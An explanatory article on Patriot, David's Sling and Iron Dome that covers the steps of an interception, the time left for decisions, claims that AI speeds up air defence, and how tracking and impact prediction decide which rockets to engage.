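# Automated interceptor allocation among Patriot, David's Sling and Iron Dome, and the shrinking time to decide

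## What are Patriot, David's Sling and Iron Dome, and how does an interception work?

Patriot, David's Sling and Iron Dome are ground-based air defence systems. Each uses radar to find missiles, rockets, drones or aircraft and fires guided missiles, called interceptors, to destroy them before they arrive. Patriot is American, Iron Dome is Israeli, and companies from both countries developed David's Sling together. Armies field all three in batteries. A battery, also called a fire unit in Patriot texts, has a radar, a control station and launchers, and can fight on its own.

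When many weapons arrive at once, several batteries may be able to reach one of them while only a single battery can reach another. Software does much of the work of allocating interceptors in the little time available. No country is known to own all three systems today. Israel owned all three from 2017 until it retired its Patriots in 2024 and 2025. The nearest equivalents now are allied forces that fight side by side and countries that hold or have ordered two of the three.

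### The three systems

Iron Dome has the shortest range of the three. The Israeli company Rafael built it to stop the rockets that Hamas and other groups fire from Gaza, and it entered service in 2011. Its crews now also use it against mortar shells, drones and some missiles. Its interceptor, Tamir, explodes close to the target. Each launcher holds 20 interceptors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025).

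David's Sling intercepts weapons that are too heavy or come from too far away for Iron Dome, such as the long-range rockets and cruise missiles of Iran and Lebanon's Hezbollah. A cruise missile is powered throughout its flight, like a small pilotless aircraft. Rafael developed the system with the American company RTX, formerly Raytheon, and Israel declared it operational in April 2017. Its interceptor, the Stunner, destroys the target by colliding with it, a method called hit-to-kill.

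Patriot is the oldest of the three systems and by far the most widespread. The US Army fielded it in the 1980s against aircraft. Later versions added a defence against ballistic missiles, which a rocket motor drives upward before they coast along a curve to the target. RTX makes the battery and some of the interceptors, and Lockheed Martin makes others. The two most important interceptors here are the older GEM-T, which explodes near its target, and the newer PAC-3 MSE, which is hit-to-kill, meaning it destroys its target by colliding with it. El Español's *El Ejército de EEUU quiere multiplicar por ocho la compra de misiles* (2026) describes the PAC-3 MSE as mainly a weapon against tactical (shorter-range) ballistic missiles, though it can also engage cruise missiles and advanced aircraft. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International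 Studies in Washington, reports that 17 countries besides the United States and Ukraine use Patriot interceptors.

The three systems' interceptors differ greatly in price. The US Army requested $12.2 billion for 2,798 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in its 2027 budget, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors*. That averages about $4.4 million each. A Stunner costs about $1 million, according to a November 2026 Bloomberg report published in the Hindustan Times as *As Iran war tensions rise, Israel moves to cheaper air defence*. For Iron Dome, the Congressional Research Service says only that a conventional interceptor of this kind costs tens of thousands of dollars to make. One PAC-3 MSE therefore costs as much as about four Stunners, and one Stunner as much as ten or more Tamirs. In July 2026, Aviation Week's *Lockheed Martin Announces Lower-Cost Patriot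 Interceptor* reported that the company had announced a cheaper Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 ACE, for the European market.

| | Iron Dome | David's Sling | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original targets | Short-range rockets, artillery and mortar shells | Heavy rockets, cruise missiles, aircraft, drones | Aircraft; later also ballistic and cruise missiles |
| Approximate reach | 4–70 km at first, since extended | 40–300 km by design | GEM-T: about 160 km against aircraft; PAC-3 MSE: some tens of km against ballistic missiles (commonly quoted figures) |
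| Interceptor | Tamir, explodes near the target | Stunner, hit-to-kill | GEM-T, explodes near the target; PAC-3 MSE, hit-to-kill |
| Cost per interceptor | Tens of thousands of dollars (2025) | About $1 million (2026) | PAC-3 MSE: about $4.4 million (2027 budget request) |
| In service since | 2011 | 2017 | 1980s |

Published range figures mix how far an interceptor can fly with how far away the attacker can be when he launches. The Congressional Research Service calls Iron Dome's 4 to 70 km an intercept range, but *Από το Iron Dome στο THAAD*, a Reuters factbox carried by the Greek site Liberal.gr in February 2026, gives the same numbers as the range of the rockets the system was meant to stop. The Congressional Research Service's figures for David's Sling also describe the attacking weapon. A ballistic missile launched from farther away arrives faster and so is harder to hit, but the launch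 distance does not indicate how much ground one battery can protect.

The design figures are also not fixed limits. In June 2025 Israeli crews first used David's Sling against Iranian ballistic missiles and shot down several that had come from 1,500 km away, five times the upper figure in the table. Fabian reports in *Israel said to upgrade David's Sling system* that Israel used it this way again, extensively, in the 2026 war with Iran and has since upgraded it to handle a wider range of ballistic missiles. Bloomberg's report now rates it as roughly equivalent to Patriot.

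### The layers

Israel arranges its systems in layers, so that if a weapon gets past one, another may still intercept it. Iron Dome and a new laser, Iron Beam, form the bottom layer, and David's Sling forms the middle. The upper layer consists of Arrow 2, which intercepts ballistic missiles high in the atmosphere, and Arrow 3, which intercepts them in space. In October 2024, the United States sent Israel a battery of its own upper-layer system, THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), which intercepts ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight.

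The layers overlap, so there is sometimes a choice of which system to use against a threat. Israeli commanders fired David's Sling at Iranian missiles partly to save Arrow 3 interceptors, which by Fabian's figures can cost more than $2.5 million each. When Iron Dome, David's Sling and Patriot can all reach a drone, the cheapest interceptor that can stop it is usually the best choice. There is much less to decide with an ordinary short-range rocket, because Iron Dome was built for that target.

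### Who could face a choice among all three?

Israel received its first Patriots during the 1991 Gulf War. It operated the GEM-T version, reportedly in eight batteries, according to TWZ's *Dozens Of Israeli Patriot Missiles Sent To Ukraine*. From April 2017, when David's Sling became operational, the Israeli Air Force commanded Patriot, David's Sling and Iron Dome.

Reports give two dates for Israel's retirement of Patriot. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) states that the Israeli Air Force officially decommissioned Patriot in April 2024, and that in January 2025 the US military moved about 90 Patriot interceptors from storage in Israel to Poland, for delivery to Ukraine. In *Israel retires last Patriots*, a report from the defence publisher Janes, Lappin and Binnie write that on 26 September, evidently in 2025, the air force revealed that Battalion 138, the last unit with Patriots, had retrained on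 Iron Dome and was protecting the southern port of Eilat. Both accounts can be right if the first date marks the formal retirement and the second the conversion of the last crews. Israel wanted to replace its last foreign air defence system with one that its own engineers could upgrade quickly. Lappin and Binnie add that the battalion had rarely made an interception with its Patriots before the war, so even while Israel owned all three systems, it must rarely have had a real choice among them.

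The United States has owned two of the three systems, Patriot and Iron Dome. In August 2019 the US Army agreed to buy two Iron Dome batteries for $373 million. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Finalizes Deal to Purchase 2 Iron Dome Systems from Israel*, the purchase included 12 launchers, two radars, two battle management centres and 240 interceptors. That is six launchers, one radar, one control centre and 120 interceptors per battery. The Army wanted them as a stopgap against cruise missiles but hardly used them. One went to Guam for a two-week exercise in 2021, and otherwise they were used for training or kept with a unit in Washington state. In late 2023 the Army leased both to Israel for 11 months, with the possibility of a sale. Judson (2023), in *Israel may buy back Iron Dome air defense batteries*, reported that the Army had no plans to buy more or to integrate Iron Dome into its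 wider air defences. It is unclear what happened to the two batteries after the lease. The US Marine Corps is also buying Tamir interceptors for its own medium-range system, which uses parts of Iron Dome.

Greece is the clearest coming case. It already has Patriot batteries, and on 31 August 2026 it signed a €3 billion contract for an Israeli-built air defence network (Scheer and Papadimas, 2026, *Israel signs $3.5 billion air defense deal with Greece*). The package includes David's Sling, two other Israeli missile systems (Spyder and Barak MX) and a new national command system, but not Iron Dome. The Greek defence minister expects the whole network to be fully operational within 35 months, or by about mid-2029, according to JNS's *Israel, Greece ink $3.5 billion ‘Achilles Shield’ defense pact* (2026). The existing Patriots are to join the network, according to Weiss (2026, *Greece to buy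 $3.6 billion Israeli air defense network*). If that happens, one Greek command post will choose between Patriot and David's Sling.

The United Arab Emirates had a different pair during the 2026 war with Iran. It owns Patriot, and Israel sent it Iron Dome batteries and people to help operate them. The US ambassador to Israel disclosed this in May (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*), and an Israeli minister later confirmed it. Finland and Romania have no such pair. Finland has ordered David's Sling but has no Patriots. Romania has Patriots, and there was talk of its buying Iron Dome, but the contract it signed with Rafael in 2026 is for Spyder (Romania Insider, *Romania acquires Israeli SPYDER mobile air defense systems worth EUR 2 bln*).

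For now, all three systems could defend the same area only in a coalition, for example if American Patriot crews deployed to Israel beside Israeli batteries. The American and Israeli chains of command would then have to agree on who shoots at what.

### One interception, step by step

Suppose an enemy fires a ballistic missile at a port city protected by a Patriot battery and a David's Sling battery.

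An interception begins with detecting the missile. Satellites may pick up the heat of the launch, and ground radars detect the missile once it climbs above their horizon. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure an object's distance. The direction of the echo gives the object's bearing and height. Long-range radars give the most warning, and the United States has kept one in Israel, with American crews, since 2008.

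A single echo gives little information, so the computer joins successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and type. Once a ballistic missile's motor has burned out, gravity and air resistance shape most of its path, so the computer can use the track to calculate a predicted impact point, the place where the missile will land if nothing stops it. This estimate improves as more echoes come in. The paths of drones and cruise missiles are much harder to predict because they can turn at any moment.

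Next, the crew and the software identify the object. Speed, height and the shape of the path distinguish a ballistic missile from an airliner fairly well. The system can also send an aircraft a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. A missing answer does not prove that the aircraft is hostile, since the equipment may be broken or switched off. Iron Dome's software also checks where a rocket is predicted to land, and the battery does not fire if that point is in open ground.

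The battle manager, the software and control post that rank threats and assign interceptors to them, then has to choose a battery. For each battery, the software looks for an intercept point, the place and moment at which interceptor and target would meet. It uses this to work out the engagement window, the period in which that battery can launch and still hit. If the battery fires too early, the target will still be out of reach when the interceptor arrives, and if it fires too late, the interceptor cannot get there in time. The software also needs a kill probability, the chance that one interceptor will destroy its target. A kill probability of 0.8 means that about eight shots in ten succeed.

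Choosing which battery should fire is a simple comparison when there are two batteries and one incoming missile. It is harder with six batteries and fifty missiles, because an interceptor assigned to one target is unavailable for the others. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. An attacker can also try to overwhelm the defence with a saturation attack, sending more weapons at once than it can track, assign interceptors to or shoot at.

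Engagement authority, the right to order or permit a launch, belongs to a named commander or post. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement but fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. This difference matters more as faster weapons, larger attacks and faster machines leave people less time to assess a threat and decide, a trend known as time compression.

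After launch, the interceptor flies toward the intercept point, well ahead of the target's current position. The ground radar keeps following the target, and the control station sends corrections by radio if the forecast changes. Near the end, a sensor in the interceptor's nose, the seeker, helps steer it in. A Tamir or a GEM-T then explodes near the target and sprays it with fragments, while a Stunner or a PAC-3 MSE has to hit it. A direct hit requires far more accuracy but is more likely to destroy a ballistic missile's warhead, which fragments may only knock off course.

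The last step is to assess the result. The radar shows whether the track has broken up or is continuing as before, though falling debris can make this unclear for some seconds. If the missile is intact and an engagement window is still open, the same battery or another one can try again. A weapon that gets past the defence is called a leaker. In March 2026, David's Sling engaged two Iranian ballistic missiles but failed to stop them, and they hit the southern Israeli cities of Dimona and Arad, injuring nearly 200 people. The Israeli military attributed the failures to unrelated errors.

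Figures for interception success rates come mostly from the systems' makers and operators. Rafael claims that Iron Dome has made more than 5,000 interceptions, with a success rate above 90 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Israeli officers refused to give any figures for its performance in the days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when many officials were warning against telling enemies too much.

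## How much time does a defender have, and which part of it can a computer shorten?

The time a defender has depends first on how long the incoming weapon stays in the air. Rockets and ballistic missiles coast for most of their flight, so school physics gives a fair estimate. Suppose the weapon leaves the ground at full speed at an angle of 45 degrees, over flat ground and without air resistance. Its flight time T is then

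T = √(2R/g)

where R is the distance from launcher to target and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The formula follows from two facts. A weapon launched at speed v at 45 degrees travels a distance of v²/g, so to cover the distance R it needs a speed of √(gR). The upward part of that speed is v/√2. Gravity takes v/(g√2) seconds to stop the climb and the same time again to bring the weapon down, which adds up to √(2R/g).

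A rocket fired from 10 km away arrives in about 45 seconds, one from 40 km in about 90 seconds, and a missile from 300 km in about 4 minutes. Flight time grows with the square root of distance, so four times the distance only doubles the flight time.

An attacker can shorten these times by firing at a flatter angle. For a launch angle θ, the formula becomes √(2R tan θ/g). At 30 degrees, a rocket covers 40 km in 69 seconds instead of 90, and needs only about 7 percent more speed at launch. Air resistance increases the extra speed needed somewhat, since a flatter path keeps the rocket in denser air.

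The formula underestimates the time of long flights. At 1,500 km, roughly how far some Iranian missiles fly to reach Israel, it gives a little over 9 minutes. Al Jazeera's *Israel-Iran conflict* and The Week's *How long will it take for Iranian ballistic missiles and drones* (2025) both put the flight at about 12 minutes. Most of the gap arises because a real missile starts from rest, climbs steeply and needs a minute or more to reach full speed. The Earth also curves away beneath the missile, so it has farther to fall, which adds about 40 seconds at this distance. Other published figures range from around 10 minutes, in The Times of Israel, to "as little as 15 minutes", in Euronews' *What to know about Iran’s missiles and Israel’s air defence system* (2025). Flight times vary because Iran is a large country and its missiles differ.

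Cruise missiles and drones are far slower. From Iran, a cruise missile needs almost two hours to reach Israel and a drone up to nine, according to Al Jazeera. But they can fly low enough to stay below a ground radar's horizon until they are close. For a radar antenna 10 metres up and a cruise missile flying at 50 metres, the horizon is about 42 km away. At 250 metres per second, the missile covers that distance in less than three minutes, which is all the time the defender has unless an aircraft or more distant radar has picked it up earlier.

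### What remains for deciding

The crew has only part of the flight time to decide. Military Times' *Patriot air defense interception is costly* (2026) traces a Patriot engagement from detection to interception, and every step except the order to fire reduces the time left for that decision.

The table below subtracts those steps from the flight time. The flight times come from the formula, but the step durations are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not measurements of any battery's performance. The table includes a margin before impact because the interceptor has to meet its target well above the ground.

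| Seconds | Rocket from 10 km | Rocket from 40 km | Missile from 300 km, detected soon after launch | Missile from 300 km, detected 100 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total flight time | 45 | 90 | 247 | 247 |
| Launch to detection | 5 | 10 | 30 | 165 |
| Building a track | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Delay between order and launch | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Interceptor flight | 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Margin before impact | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
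| **Left for deciding** | **17** | **52** | **167** | **32** |

The last two columns assume the same missile, interceptor and computer, but differ in when the missile is detected. In one case, a satellite or distant radar passes on a warning half a minute after launch. In the other, the battery depends on its own radar, which first picks up the missile 100 km away. The missile covers ground at about 1.2 km per second, so it is then 82 seconds from impact. Late detection cuts the time for deciding from nearly three minutes to about half a minute.

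A crew with 167 seconds can check the identification again, ask a higher command post or wait for a better track before firing, as long as it launches within the engagement window. It may also have time for a second shot if the first interceptor misses and the target comes within reach early enough. On the table's assumptions, a second shot takes at least another 35 seconds: 5 to assess the result of the first, 5 to launch and 25 to fly, so the crew with 32 seconds gets only one. NDTV's *How Israel And US Use Missile Defence Systems* (2025) describes the same time pressure between layers, where the lower layer has only seconds to launch and strike if a long-range interceptor misses in space.

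Israel's public alerts give some idea of how much detection varies in practice. For attacks from Iran, the Home Front Command, the military body that warns civilians, sends an early warning to phones and later sounds sirens in the places at risk. The early warning usually comes at least five minutes before the sirens, according to The Jerusalem Post, but the gap can be much shorter. The Times of Israel's *Home Front Command issues shorter alerts for Iranian missiles this evening* lists gaps of three, one and two minutes on one Friday evening in 2026, six minutes that morning, seven the night before, and roughly four and eight on earlier days.

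Computer speed is unlikely to explain why warning times changed so much between morning and evening. The military did not explain the short warnings, but officials told The Times of Israel that the time available depends on several factors related to detecting the missiles. Warning times are an imperfect measure of how long a battery has, because officials also choose when to alert the public. Even so, the spread from one minute to eight is much larger than any difference a faster processor could make.

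Attackers can also reduce the time a defender has by destroying the radars that give early warning. During the 2026 war, Iran appears to have destroyed an American AN/TPY-2 radar in Jordan, the type used by THAAD, and damaged a larger early-warning radar in Qatar, according to TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages*. David Shank, the retired US Army colonel whom TWZ interviewed, said that one Patriot battery's radar can stand in for another's if the two are close enough. That keeps the launchers usable but does not replace a radar with a much longer range.

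### Many threats at once

Thirty seconds may be enough to decide about one missile, but not about 60. Suppose an operator needs 5 seconds to look at each threat and approve or reject an engagement, and all the threats have the same 30-second window. The operator can decide on six of them. If 60 arrive together, the operator has no time to decide on the other 54.

More generally, the number of threats a crew can settle is

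N = m × W/d

where m is the number of operators working in parallel, W is the window and d is the time per decision. To deal with all 60 threats, a single operator would have to decide every half second, which is hardly long enough to read a line on a screen. Ten operators could manage at 5 seconds each, but only if someone divided the threats among them so that two did not fire at the same missile. One operator working at 5 seconds per threat would need 300 seconds, which is longer than the entire flight of a missile from 300 km away.

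The operator's workload depends on whether the threats arrive together or one after another. If the same 60 arrive evenly over ten minutes, there is one every 10 seconds, and the operator is busy only half the time. Iran launched about 370 ballistic missiles at Israel in roughly the first four days of the June 2025 war, according to an Israeli military count reported by Euronews. Spread evenly, that would have been about one every 16 minutes, but Iran fired them in barrages. The size of a barrage determines how many decisions fall within the same half minute.

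Software can remove threats that need no decision, as Iron Dome's does with rockets bound for open ground. American air defenders likewise let a missile land in uninhabited desert, Shank told TWZ. If 40 of the 60 weapons in the example were heading for empty ground and the software correctly filtered them out, the operator would decide on 6 of 20 instead of 6 of 60, but 14 dangerous weapons would still get no decision. Ranking the threats would at least ensure that the operator spent the 30 seconds on the six worst.

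In Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn*, Ran Kochav, a reserve brigadier general who once commanded Israel's air defences, says an operator facing a thousand rockets or a swarm of 2,000 drones cannot make full use of the data without artificial intelligence. At 5 seconds each, one person would need 83 minutes to examine a thousand rockets, and no realistic number of operators could examine each one separately. The drones would take almost three hours, but a drone may need nine hours to fly from Iran. For slow weapons detected early, the number of interceptors and the time each drone spends within reach of a battery may therefore matter more than the speed of deciding.

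### Who claims a cut from minutes to fractions of a second?

Descriptions of military AI often include claims of dramatic gains in speed. The statement that automation cuts air defence response from minutes to fractions of a second combines several such claims about different tasks.

The closest match in wording comes from Osborn (2026), writing for the military news site Warrior Maven in November. He reports that AI-enabled networks now cut the time from sensor to shooter "from minutes to milliseconds". He is describing Next-Generation Command and Control, a US Army programme that connects drones, artillery, tanks and aircraft so that they can attack targets. It is not an air defence system. Osborn gives no measurement, and a few lines later he writes of a drop from minutes to seconds. Starting from one minute, a drop to one second is a 60-fold gain, while a drop to one millisecond is a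 60,000-fold gain. The Army officer he quotes says only that the work is now faster and more accurate.

Ynetnews uses the phrase "fractions of a second" to describe an Israeli system that predicts where missiles will land and recommends which public alert to issue, to whom and when. The system bases its predictions on records of some 60,000 earlier flight paths. A faster and more precise forecast gives people more time to reach shelter, but it is not evidence that a battery launches any sooner. The article gives no test results and does not compare the system's speed with its predecessor's.

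Gândul's *Cum schimbă inteligența artificială războiul modern* reports another widely repeated claim, made on 11 March 2026 by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command. He said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds, and that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. He was describing American strikes on Iran. Choosing targets for an air campaign used to mean collecting reports from many places and passing them up several levels of command, which took hours that AI tools could cut. An air defence crew never had those hours, because a missile from 300 km away lands in about four minutes.

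Gândul also quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who says the makers of such systems are selling speed. Lockheed Martin's advertising fits that description. Its *Speed Wins Modern Defense* offers "instant threat identification", and its article about the PAC-3 MSE credits AI with faster decisions (Lockheed Martin, 2025), but neither gives a figure.

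None of these statements concerns the choice between batteries, and none includes measurements of an interception before and after automation. Official research targets are more modest. In a call for proposals posted on HigherGov as *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)*, the US Space Force seeks methods that cut operator workload by at least 25 percent and delay in the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to destroying it, by at least 50 percent. A 50 percent cut would reduce a one-minute process to 30 seconds. The call concerns battle management in space and sets a minimum, so it does not rule out larger gains elsewhere.

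### Which delays can software shorten?

Calculating which batteries can intercept which incoming weapons can easily take a fraction of a second. With 60 incoming weapons and 6 batteries, there are 360 pairs. If the software tries 100 possible intercept points for each pair, and each trial takes 1,000 arithmetic operations, the total is 36 million operations. A processor that performs a billion operations per second finishes in about 0.04 seconds. Finding the best way to allocate the interceptors takes more computation. Patriot's computers have done intercept calculations of this kind since the 1980s on much slower hardware, so a modern system that does them in milliseconds does not save minutes over the old one.

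Computing takes longer when the software has to combine many kinds of data. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, was seeking such software, called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. Michael Peck reports in Military Times that it is meant to combine radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of missile and space threats. The unit wants results on the screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes per minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes.

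This requirement is a useful benchmark because it specifies a step and how long that step may take. The time is measured from when data arrive to when the result appears, so it includes threat assessment but not approval, launch or interceptor flight. The requirement describes what the Pentagon wants to buy, not what a product has achieved. A battery that tracks a rocket with its own radar has a simpler job and may well be faster. But if the Pentagon would accept two to five seconds for assessment alone, a fraction of a second for the whole response is hard to believe.

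Data delay is the time information takes to travel from the sensor to the people and computers that use it. A good link keeps this short. *Think fast* (Oxford, 2024), an article based on material from Raytheon, reports that satellite data reach a US Space Force operator's screen in under a second, and the operator then has to understand them. The delay grows when a warning passes through several command posts, especially if people relay it by voice. Software that connects the posts directly can save a good deal of time, perhaps even minutes where it replaces a chain of telephone calls. It can do little to shorten the wait for radar echoes.

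Missile flight usually takes more time than computing, and faster software does not make an interceptor fly faster. In the table, even an instant decision would put the interception of the 10 km rocket at least 23 seconds after its launch: 5 for detection, 5 for tracking, 3 for the launch delay and 10 for the interceptor's flight. Better planning can sometimes save time by changing how the interceptor flies. GovExec (2024) describes an example from the large ground-based interceptors that defend the US homeland by stopping long-range missiles in space. Each has three rocket stages, and the part that hits the target could not separate until all three had burned. Engineers made it possible to choose between two and three stages. Collins, of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that this gained "minutes" of additional space for interception and decision. Those interceptors cross thousands of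 kilometres, whereas a Tamir flies for only 10 or 15 seconds, so changing its flight plan could not save minutes.

Fractions of a second decide the outcome in one part of the flight. According to NDTV, a ballistic missile in space travels at about two miles (3.2 km) per second, and the interceptor has only a fraction of a second to correct its course. The missile moves about 32 metres in a hundredth of a second, too fast for a person to steer a direct hit, so the interceptor's own computer has to do it. The computer does this after someone has decided to fire, so it doesn't give that person any more time to decide.

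In the American engagements that Shank described to TWZ, a human decision maker still directs a lower-level unit to engage a specific target. Software can shorten this approval step indirectly by showing the operator fewer threats, ranking them and explaining each recommendation. If that cuts a decision from 5 seconds to 3, then in 30 seconds one operator can decide on 10 threats instead of 6. Automatic mode saves more time, but it does so by removing the human check of the target.

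In RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary on American strikes in Iran, Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia ask whether people deliberate any faster when the cycle around them speeds up. They warn that the technology may come to drive human decisions instead of supporting them. They are writing about attacks on ground targets, which a commander can often postpone. An air defence crew usually cannot postpone an interception, so it is likely to face stronger pressure to accept the computer's recommendation.

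In the table's late-detection case, early warning would save far more time than faster processing. Suppose processing takes 5 of the 10 seconds spent building the track. Cutting it to 2 seconds, the Defense Innovation Unit's preferred figure, would give the crew 3 more seconds, which is too little for even one more decision at 5 seconds each. Early warning from a satellite or distant radar would give the crew 135 more seconds, enough for 27 more decisions.

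## How does the computer work out which threats matter and which batteries can reach them?

For each object the radar detects, the computer predicts where it will land and what it could hit there. Engineers call this threat evaluation. The computer also calculates which batteries can still get an interceptor to the object in time. Both calculations start from the radar's track of the object, so an error in the track affects both.

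### From echoes to a track

Every radar measurement is slightly wrong. Errors in direction matter most at long range, because the same angle spans a greater distance farther away. An error of one milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, shifts the measured position of an object 40 km away about 40 metres to one side. *Collaborative Multi-Radars Tracking by Distributed Auctions* (2022), a paper on dividing targets among radars, represents the combined uncertainty in distance and direction as an ellipse around the measured position.

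The paper uses a Kalman filter, a common method of tracking, to anticipate the next measurement. The filter predicts where the object should be when the next echo arrives. It then places the new estimate between the prediction and the measurement, closer to whichever is more reliable. For a single distance, the rule is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P/(P + M)

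where P is the square of the prediction's typical error and M is the square of the measurement's. Suppose the filter predicts a distance of 20,000 metres with a typical error of 20 metres, and the radar measures 20,050 metres with a typical error of 40. K is then 400/2,000, or 0.2, and the new estimate is 20,010 metres. Its typical error is about 18 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement.

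When several radars follow the same missile, the software also has to match their tracks to a single object. The battalion's control post does this for a Patriot battalion, which normally has six batteries, according to the US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987). It also corrects for slight misalignments between the radars. If the software merges two missiles into one track, one of them may get no interceptor, and if it counts one missile twice, two batteries may fire at it.

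### Classifying the object

The computer needs to know what kind of object it is tracking, because a rocket and a drone move in different ways. According to a US Army manual, the THAAD system's radar classifies each object as air-breathing (with an engine that needs air, like an aircraft or cruise missile), ballistic or other. The radar then tries to match a ballistic missile to a known type, such as the Soviet-designed SS-21. It classifies the missile as a threat or not based on its predicted impact point.

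The 1987 Patriot manual describes a points system for classifying aircraft. The software adds points for signs that an aircraft is friendly, such as keeping to a safe corridor, and subtracts points for signs that it is hostile, such as entering prohibited airspace or jamming the radar. The total determines whether the aircraft counts as a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. A valid coded reply to a radio query makes it a "true friend" whatever the total. The Army supplied separate sets of points for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight could count as unknown in peacetime and hostile in wartime.

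Patriot then builds a "to-be-engaged queue" of the most threatening targets that it may engage. A classification error can put a harmless object in this queue, such as a friendly aircraft that the software has labeled a missile.

### Predicting the impact point

The computer predicts where a ballistic missile will land from the missile's estimated position and velocity. It calculates the effects of gravity and air drag, moves the missile forward by a small time step, and repeats this until the path reaches the ground. *Overview of the Fire Control Loop Process for Aegis LEAP Intercept* (Landis, 2001) describes the procedure for a planned test of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air defence system. After the target's motor burned out, the software was to project its path to the point of impact, or "splash". If that point lay within a preset area, the system would issue an engagement order.

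The prediction depends heavily on the estimate of the missile's velocity. An error of 10 metres per second becomes an error of 600 metres after a minute. The velocity estimate improves quickly as the track gets longer, because the radar has more echoes, spread over a longer stretch of the path. For sideways motion, which gravity does not affect, the typical error in speed is about

σ√12/(T√n)

where σ is the typical error of one position measurement, T is the length of the track in seconds and n is the number of echoes. At a steady rate of echoes, a track ten times as long cuts the error in speed about 32-fold.

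Suppose a rocket will land 60 seconds after the first echo. The radar gets ten echoes a second, each with a sideways error of 40 metres. The predicted impact point is in open ground, and the straight edge of a large town lies 500 metres to one side. The table shows how the error in the prediction shrinks, assuming the predicted point doesn't move.

| Length of track | Typical error in sideways speed | Typical sideways error at impact | Chance that the rocket hits the town |
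|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 44 m/s | 2,600 m | 42% |
| 5 seconds | 3.9 m/s | 225 m | 1.3% |
| 10 seconds | 1.4 m/s | 76 m | Practically zero |

After one second, the computer can hardly tell whether the rocket threatens the town. After ten, it can rule this out.

In practice, more radar echoes do not remove all the error. If the crew has set up the radar slightly out of line, every echo is wrong in the same direction. Drag is also uncertain, because it depends on the weapon's weight and shape. *Virtual Target Trajectory Prediction for Stochastic Targets* (2025) simulates falling objects whose ballistic coefficient, a measure of how well they keep their speed in air, ranges from 200 to 800 kilograms per square metre. Random disturbances spread out their possible positions over a 100-second flight. Wind adds to the uncertainty, and *Prediction and Control of Projectile Impact Point using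 Approximate Statistical Moments* (2017) treats it as a random process because sensors cannot measure it accurately enough in time. These errors shrink as the weapon approaches, since it has less of its flight left.

Operators can see on their screens how uncertain the predicted impact point is. *Arrow 2 Theatre Ballistic Missile Defence System, Israel*, a text posted on the military forum DefenceTalk, describes a map that shows the point as an ellipse, which shrinks as data come in. Israel's public warnings narrow in a similar way. In Globes' *Interception is not 100% but percentages are very high*, Hilla Haddad Chmelnik, a former member of the Iron Dome development team, explains that the early warning covers a wide area because the missile is still at the beginning of its flight. As it gets closer, the military can limit the sirens to the places at risk, so many people get a warning on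 their phones but never hear a siren.

### Why Iron Dome leaves some rockets alone

Iron Dome compares the predicted impact area with a map of the places it defends. In its first combat interception, in April 2011, the battle manager forecast an impact in Ashkelon, a city of more than 130,000 people, and the crew had to decide whether to fire. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Iron Dome's current capabilities are light years beyond its original design* (2021) gives this account from Rafael.

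Leaving harmless rockets alone saves many interceptors. In May 2023, Palestinian Islamic Jihad fired about 104 rockets from Gaza. According to Israeli military figures reported by World Israel News, Iron Dome intercepted 24 of them, or 90 percent of those heading for populated areas. Another 48 landed in open areas of southern Israel, 14 fell short in Gaza, 11 fell into the sea and 7 landed in unknown places. These figures imply that about 27 rockets were heading for populated areas, so roughly three quarters of the 104 needed no interceptor.

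Success rates for Iron Dome normally leave out the rockets that it lets through on purpose. The Times of Israel's *Army reportedly looking into why Iron Dome missing missiles* describes a barrage of 22 rockets. Iron Dome shot down four, five hit populated areas, and the other 13 landed in open ground. The newspaper leaves out those 13 and calculates a success rate of four out of nine, or 44 percent.

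How likely must a hit be before it is worth firing? Let p be the chance that the rocket will hit a defended place, k the kill probability, L the expected loss from a hit and c the cost of an interceptor. Firing is worthwhile if

p × k × L > c

or if p is greater than c/(kL). Suppose an interceptor costs $50,000 and has a kill probability of 0.9, and a hit would cause $10 million of harm on average, counting deaths and injuries. The threshold is then about 0.6 percent. In the earlier example, the computer would recommend firing after five seconds, when the chance of a hit is 1.3 percent, but not after ten. Waiting would save an interceptor if the battery could spare five more seconds. The threshold should also rise when interceptors are scarce, because an interceptor's value then depends on the later attacks it could stop as well as on its price.

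A low threshold leads to false alarms. One night in March 2018, Iron Dome fired at machine-gun fire from a Hamas exercise in Gaza. *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) reports about 20 interceptors, while *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports 10. At about $50,000 each, the interceptors cost between $500,000 and $1 million. Sirens sent thousands of people to shelters, and the army fired tank shells at two Hamas positions.

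Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, denied any human or technical error. The military had made the system more sensitive because it expected unrest in Gaza, and the gunfire had looked in every way like a ballistic threat to a nearby community. Ahronheim quotes him as saying "we had five seconds to decide". Haimovich described a constant tension between detecting every threat and avoiding unnecessary launches.

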